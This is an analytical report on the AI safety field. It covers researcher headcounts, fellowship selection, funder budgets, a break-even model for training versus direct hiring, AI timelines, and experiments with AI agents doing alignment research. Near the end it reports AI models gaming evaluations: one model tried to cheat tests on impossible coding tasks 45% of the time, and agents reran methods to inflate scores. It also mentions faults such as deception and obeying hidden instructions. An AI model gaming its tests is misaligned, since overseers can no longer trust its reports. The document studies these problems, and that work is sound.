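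Some alumni do plan such a move. One told MATS they planned to work out how to break neural networks into parts so that interpretability could "get started properly". This was meant to enable research on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed agents, which was in turn meant to enable alignment research. This is the stepping-stone strategy applied to one career. Another had about ten ideas and meant to start with "the quicker, tractable ones". The survey recorded these intentions, but it can't show whether anyone reached the later steps.

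Counts of the whole field give a rough idea of where the jobs are. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that 67 active organisations employed the equivalent of 604 full-time people on technical AI safety. The estimates are partly intuitive and rest on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Adding up the organisations by category gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents |
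|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| Everything else | 48 |

Only 2% of the people are in the theory row. If a programme had 100 graduates, 80 of them still in AI safety and spread across the field in the same way, fewer than two would be in theory groups.

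That is too pessimistic, because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, and all 50 at UK AISI under evaluations, although both organisations also work on scalable oversight. But even if there were four times as many theorists as McAleese counted, they would still be only 8% of the total.

Theory's share of the field also seems to have shrunk. McAleese lists the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, as ending in 2024, when the institute turned to advocacy. In the same data, theory groups had 22 of 522 people (4%) in 2023. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so the change in theory's share reflects only openings and closures. If the empirical groups were smaller in 2023 than they are now,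 theory's share was higher then and has fallen by more than the data show.

The totals depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting a model based on its outputs to improve its behaviour. Most of them are on the teams at AI companies that turn newly trained models into products. McAleese counted only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Including the product teams makes near-term work look even more dominant.

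According to the review's *Methodology* page, one person can appear under several research agendas, so the review's estimates can't be added together. The review also mostly captures work that somebody can already write a paper about, so early theoretical work may be missing. The page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, close to the 21% that McAleese found. Even so, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

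Funding is harder to divide by research area. The review does not compile funding figures, and funders group their totals by other categories. Asya writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that one team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. This total includes student groups, conferences, career advice and training programmes, and a single student group may produce both theorists and people who test chatbots.

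### Whether the field recruits the wrong people

Wentworth's selection model explains how researchers might leave hard problems for easier ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he also argues that most recruits could not have made progress on the hard problems. He blames this on student clubs associated with effective altruism, which he says supply ordinary science undergraduates when the hardest problems need roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc". Wentworth has tried training people and thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the present field.

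A later reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that he was wrong about verifiable facts, including the technical background of MATS participants. Among those who answered the 2024 survey, 20% had a PhD and 40% a master's degree. The following MATS round, in winter 2023–24, had 63 participants, 48% of whom were still studying for a degree. Neither undergraduates nor people with doctorates made up most of these groups. Degrees can't settle the disagreement, because Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree himself and says that ability and knowledge are what count.

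His claim about where recruits come from has better support. In 2023 Asya's team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and 25% put a university group in their top four, more than any other influence. But the team had chosen people who were already doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some of them worked on policy. The survey can't show how many group members left, or whether those who stayed were unable to work on hard problems.

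Kidd's own career supports neither side clearly. He helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a PhD in physics, so a student club did bring in a physicist. He then joined MATS, where Wentworth mentored him. While there, he sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme and was soon helping to run it. Training other researchers may be more valuable than anything he would have discovered, but it took him away from research on the hard problems.

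The way programmes choose people may matter more than where they look for them. For its summer 2026 round, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the whole score. Machine learning and software engineering made up the rest, or 28% of the whole score. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they applied for, which would lower a physicist's research score from 90 to 54.

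These are sensible rules for choosing people to run experiments on language models, and the pivot penalty is some reason to favour relevant experience. They would also exclude many of the people Wentworth wants. But MATS has a separate theory track, and it introduced this centralised scoring after he wrote his post, so the formula can't have caused the problem he described.

Wentworth's claim that physicists quickly see how to approach the hard problems rests on his own experience. He cites ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a gathering of people making progress. The critical reviewer answered that ILIAD's participants disagree about Wentworth's approach. Even if Wentworth is right about physicists' ability, he would still have to show that they keep working on the hard problems when results come slowly.

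### How much universities contribute

Researchers outside the AI safety community may already be doing some of this work under other names. In 2020 Gavin Leech argued that their contribution was large. The people working on safety because they feared a catastrophe were few even compared with a single academic subfield. Ordinary AI research also overlaps with near-term safety, which overlaps with long-term safety. Leech's rough estimate therefore included academics but gave them less weight because most of them had other goals.

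The result depends almost entirely on how much an academic's contribution is discounted relative to a dedicated safety researcher's. Suppose there are 100 dedicated safety researchers and 1,000 academics in related areas. The academics would count as 200 dedicated researchers at an 80% discount, twice as many as the field has, but only 20 at a 98% discount.

A critic who gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right thought the discount should be much higher than 80%. The critic argued that the core of alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with it, and guessed that dedicated researchers were producing about 70% of the valuable work. Another commenter suggested that general progress in AI helps a specialised problem a good deal at first, but that as the field branches out, less and less of the new work is closely related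 to that problem unless somebody deliberately works on it. Leech accepted that headcount was a crude measure and asked for a better one of progress on the real problem.

Research on adversarial robustness gives some support to each side. University researchers did much of it, and they gave alignment researchers better standards for testing defences, but they did not produce a method for judging work that people can't check.

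Some academics work explicitly on AI safety, and university groups account for about 130 of the 604 people on McAleese's list. But most of the field now works outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". University laboratories also can't afford to train the largest models, and journals and conferences seem slow to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Safety researchers have therefore built their own training programmes, funders and online forums.

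This has let safety researchers work fast, but it makes it harder for useful results to reach them. Transformer also reports that some researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who they think ignore mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. If they don't read academic work, it will do little for alignment even if it solves something important. A funder therefore has some control over Leech's discount, and paying a few people to follow the academic literature might reduce it more cheaply than recruiting professors.

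### A study that could settle the question

The best way to measure a training programme's effect is to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) did this for the 35 public universities in Texas, using their cut-offs in entrance test scores. Students just above and just below a cut-off were nearly alike, so later differences were probably due to admission. The typical student who just got in was 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than one who just missed, and eventually earned 8% more.

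AI safety fellowships are messier because applicants can apply to several mentors, each with different preferences. New York's public high schools have a similar system, and in *Breaking Ties*, Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and colleagues worked out how to use many cut-offs at once. They found that the city's top-rated schools improved results in mathematics, but by less than an ordinary comparison of pupils suggested. Fellowships could easily have a positive effect that is also smaller than an ordinary comparison suggests.

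MATS already has most of the necessary records. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and around 120 received offers. Each research group ranked its applicants, so a study could compare the last people to get an offer with the first people on the waiting list. If 35% of those who just got in were working on long-term problems five years later, compared with 20% of those who just missed, the study would need about 140 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably have to combine several rounds to reach that number.

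Somebody would also have to classify what these people work on. Two readers could sort each person's papers and posts into near-term and long-term work after a colleague had removed the names and any mention of the programme. Otherwise, a reader who admired MATS might judge its graduates' work more favourably. The readers should classify the original applications in the same way, since people who already worked on long-term problems when they applied did not move to them from near-term work. Using public work instead of a questionnaire would avoid missing replies, but it would leave out people at companies that don't let them publish.

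Many rejected applicants would join another fellowship, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option rather than over no training. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who were not close to the cut-off.

Researchers could use the same records to test the stepping-stone strategy. Some people apply to both the empirical and the theory track, and a few will narrowly get into one and narrowly miss the other. Whether they start on near-term or long-term work is then largely a matter of chance. If, ten years later, those who started with experiments were contributing as much to the long-term problems as those who started with theory, that would be better evidence for the strategy than any count of people still in AI safety. There might be only a handful of such people each year, so programmes would need to pool their records and start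 tracking rejected applicants now.

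## Dividing alignment funds between near-term and long-term work

Funders have to divide their money long before anyone could finish such a study, and they now have much more of it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety research, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to commit more than $1 billion this year.

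### What the main funders support

Coefficient Giving is growing fast partly because its staff think AI may transform the world within a few years. They also expect other wealthy donors to start giving soon, and they want organisations to be ready to use that money well. Hiring and planning take time, so Coefficient Giving considers a dollar today worth more to these organisations than a dollar in two years. One of its teams plans for transformative AI arriving very soon, while the others hedge across a range of possible dates.

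Its totals don't separate near-term from long-term work, but its largest grants give some idea of the balance. It has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at UK AISI. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can safely test it. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The two grants total about 17% of $1 billion. That figure is rough, because the grants may run for several years and Resolution will do experiments as well as theory, but it is far above theory's share of technical safety staff in 2025.

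The foundation's grantmakers have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which now works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, gives figures for the other funders. Many of these figures are its author's estimates, and some money may be counted twice because Longview mostly advises other donors.

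| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

UK AISI's Alignment Project is smaller but focuses more on the harder, long-term problems. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and it sought out specialists in subjects from cognitive science to learning theory. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely,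 so specialists who have just started on alignment may soon need another funder.

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund's money, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories, so company money doesn't always go to near-term work. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, has more immediate priorities: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

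Schmidt Sciences invites proposals for both near-term and long-term work in one call. The call covers why models learn the wrong goals, how to measure and correct this, and how to oversee AI when people can't judge its answers directly. Grants last one to three years and can exceed $5 million. Schmidt Sciences has also joined Google DeepMind and others to fund research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, under *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026).

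### A break-even model

Suppose a funder cares only about a hard long-term problem. It can hire people to work on that problem now, or it can train people on a near-term problem and then hire those who switch to the long-term one. The model below illustrates this choice with invented numbers.

Training costs *t* per person, and each researcher-year costs *k*. A share *s* of trainees move to the hard problem and work on it for *L* years. People who trained first have effectiveness *r*, and people the patron hires directly have effectiveness *q*, where 1 is the output of a fully capable specialist.

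For each person it trains, the patron expects to pay *t* + *skL* and to get *sLr* years of effective work. Direct hiring buys *q*/*k* effective years per dollar. Training first is therefore the better buy if:

*sLr* / (*t* + *skL*) > *q* / *k*

If *r* is greater than *q*, this rearranges to:

*s* > *qt* / (*kL*(*r* − *q*))

Let *t* be $300,000, *k* $200,000, *r* 0.8 and *q* 0.5. If people stay for ten years after moving, training first is better than direct hiring only if more than 25% of the trainees move. At exactly 25%, the patron spends an average of $800,000 per trainee and gets two effective years, the same as it would get by spending that money on direct hiring. If people stay for five years, the threshold is 50%. If only two useful years remain, the threshold is 125%, so training first can't be better. It also can't be better if *r* is no higher than *q*, however many people move.

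Nobody has measured *s* for alignment. Theory groups make up 2% of technical staff, or 8% after a generous correction, which is well below 25%. Including people who work on scalable oversight would raise the figure, but even 8% would have to more than triple to reach 25%.

The threshold falls if the near-term work is useful in itself. If each trainee's research is worth $200,000 to the patron, the net cost of training is $100,000, and the share who must move drops to about 17% for five years and 8% for ten. If the research is worth the full $300,000, the patron loses nothing even if nobody moves. But the patron should count only research that would not have happened otherwise, which excludes much of what companies already pay for.

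The threshold also falls if almost nobody suitable is available to hire. With *q* at 0.1, only about 4% of trainees have to move if those who move stay for five years, and 11% if they stay for two. More realistically, a patron can find a few excellent people to hire but no one else suitable. It should hire those few first and use the model to decide how to spend the rest of its money.

A funder could also train people on the hard problem from the start. If this costs the same as near-term training and produces equally good researchers, the better programme is the one that leaves more graduates working on the hard problem. Near-term training might still be better if many beginners on the hard problem give up, as Alice did in Wentworth's example, or because its research is useful in the meantime.

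### When the work has to be finished

The number of useful years, *L*, depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when a year of work would do the most good if a threat was probably decades away. He found reasons to work late as well as early. People see a distant problem less clearly, which Ord called nearsightedness, so early research is more likely to address the wrong thing. But some research consists of steps that have to follow one another, so a funder can't make up for a late start by hiring more people. Early work on choosing a direction, improving one's own skills and enlarging the field also brings benefits in every later year.

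Ord concluded that people should put more effort into direction, skills and growth over the decade ending in 2024, and more into particular research problems after that. Stepping-stone funding mostly buys skills and growth. If a researcher gives up a year to train two others, the two can contribute up to 18 years of work when the training starts ten years before the deadline, but only two years, as beginners, when it starts two years before. By Ord's schedule, the balance should already have moved towards research on the problems themselves, unless the deadline is still far away.

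Some forecasters think highly capable AI is very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

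Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

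If short forecasts are right, someone who starts a two-year training grant in January 2027 will finish after AI has overtaken human researchers. Human judgement may still matter then, but a funder could hardly count on the trainee doing useful work for another ten years. A theory programme that needs eight years would also finish too late, unless AI sped it up. Short forecasts therefore strengthen the case for funding work that experienced people can complete within a year or so, whether the problem is near-term or long-term.

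Ord expects a longer timeline. He said in a July 2026 interview (Wiblin 2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He spoke before METR's estimate, but one company's speed-up isn't enough to determine how far the acceleration will go. If AGI is ten or more years away, the 25% threshold applies, and both training and slow theoretical work become much more attractive.

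In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning a portfolio of work for a wide range of dates rather than picking one forecast. The break-even model uses the average of *L*, so a funder that gives equal chances to zero and ten useful years should use five, and would need more than half its trainees to move. The model treats every year of work as equally valuable. If time turns out to be short, the few remaining years may matter more than usual, which is a reason to hire more people directly.

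### AI systems as alignment researchers

A newer justification for near-term work is that the AI systems expected under the short forecasts might also do alignment research. If developers can make today's models honest and reliable, those models can help align their successors, which can help align the next generation. The AI system itself is then the capacity that carries over. A developer can assign thousands of copies of a model to a hard problem in an afternoon, for far less money than it takes to redirect a scientist, so *s* in the break-even model is close to 100%. The value of this approach depends on how good the models' research is and whether anyone can judge its quality.

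In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a test on a small version of the oversight problem. Researchers train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. A team of Claude agents scored 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains did not hold up on a production model.

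A larger experiment in August had more success with new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hidden instructions. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour.

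A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, improving from 60% to 70% on a test closes a quarter of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

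Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents picked the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

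In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker model can already do a good part of this work on a stronger one.

These faults closely resemble the near-term problems that funders have been paying people to study. If agents can fix them this cheaply, a human trainee's work on them is worth less than it was, and the case for training people this way is weaker. Anthropic similarly argues in its technical report on the April experiment that handing well-specified problems to agents would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

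Automation is hardest to trust on the vaguer problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that somebody eventually has to combine all the research into one judgement of whether the next model is safe. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all fail if it were, the chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

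Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also be dishonest, as when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks and it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, but their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

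Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the later experiment may be the release of a dangerous system. The paper's remedies are better scalable oversight and a better understanding of how training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, both of which are long-term research. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that people can't readily judge. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows that AI can do much of the near-term work, but using it on the hard problem will probably require progress on that problem first.

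Resolution hopes to make some of that progress by combining AI agents with theory, since a proof is easier to check than many experiments. But it is "not confident that automation will work in time".

### Grant designs

A funder can set grant terms that make near-term work more likely to build capacity for long-term work. The simplest way is to reserve part of the budget for long-term work. In ageing research, basic biology had no earmark like the one for Alzheimer's, and it fell far behind. Resolution worries that even its own researchers will feel drawn to urgent work on present systems. However, applicants may relabel other work to qualify for reserved money, especially if there is more than capable people can use. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes one safeguard. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring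 goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. A funder could likewise let unspent long-term money roll over to the next year.

Follow-on grants for people who move look like better value when few people would move without them. The training cost per person who moves is *t*/*s*, or $3 million if each trainee costs $300,000 and 10% move. Giving everyone who moves an extra $200,000 would pay for itself if it raised the share from 10% to 10.7%. If half would move anyway, the grant would have to raise the share to 75%. The money could cover a slow first year and a supervisor who already works on the hard problem, since doctoral applicants with such a backer faced a smaller penalty for changing field.

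But trainees also need jobs to move into. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, several times as many as worked in theory groups in 2025. It doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, though. It admits that this could harm their opportunities, and has asked for ideas, such as postdoctoral posts. A funder that pays for training could also fund those posts.

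Making tasks harder on a schedule worked well in speech recognition, but alignment tests will eventually become too hard for anyone to mark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests a way to delay this. Researchers can choose questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert can't, then test whether non-experts using a given oversight method reach the expert's answer. A funder could widen the knowledge gap between the judges and the AI every year. Schmidt Sciences already rejects proposals for new benchmarks without a credible argument that the benchmarks measure the right thing, and the same condition would be useful for each new stage.

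Researchers working on the hard problem could also help review near-term proposals, because they are the most likely to notice a method they could use. But both they and grantmakers have little time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, says the foundation closed an open call for research proposals so that staff could look for founders of new organisations. A commenter replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to judge grants, and distributes millions of dollars that way. Hard-problem researchers could review proposals for similarly short periods.

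Alignment researchers should not control all the money. They disagree about which approaches are promising, and the cancer virus programme was criticised for conflicts of interest. Resolution has a small budget for passing grants on to other groups, which gives its researchers some say without making them the only people who decide what the field funds.

### The cases for leaning each way

The case for a mostly near-term portfolio is strongest if powerful AI arrives in the next two or three years. Nobody would have time to complete a theory of alignment, but people could still catch a dangerous model, secure its weights or persuade a company to delay a release. Even a partial safeguard might keep AI systems honest enough to help with what comes next. Theoretical work might also produce nothing, and Resolution concedes that no single known approach is highly likely to succeed.

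Funders who divide their money between near-term and long-term work should avoid funding work that companies will do anyway. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, compares AI with aviation and finance, which have incident investigators and independent auditors. A company has little reason to pay for an auditor who might stop it selling its product, so a funder's money could make a large difference in auditing.

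The case for a mostly long-term portfolio also rests on what others won't fund. Companies will pay to fix faults that customers notice, and agents are making those fixes cheap. Neither is true of methods for judging work that people can't check. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving says he expects a "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence, and success with today's models would then be a poor guide to what will work. If AI takes longer than the shortest forecasts suggest, or governments slow it down, long-term researchers will also need the years they can get now, because their work has steps that must be done in order and more money later can't make up for lost time.

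The case for putting additional charitable money into long-term work looks stronger, provided that donors can find people able to do it. That case depends less on the unmeasured share of trainees who later move from near-term to long-term problems. The results would also be useful even if AI systems end up doing most of the research, because people would still need to know whether to trust those systems. This doesn't justify abandoning independent testing of the models that companies are about to release. A small donor can reasonably put everything into whichever kind of work others neglect. Coefficient Giving has more reason to keep funding both, because it supplies more than half of the money in the table and so largely decides what is neglected.
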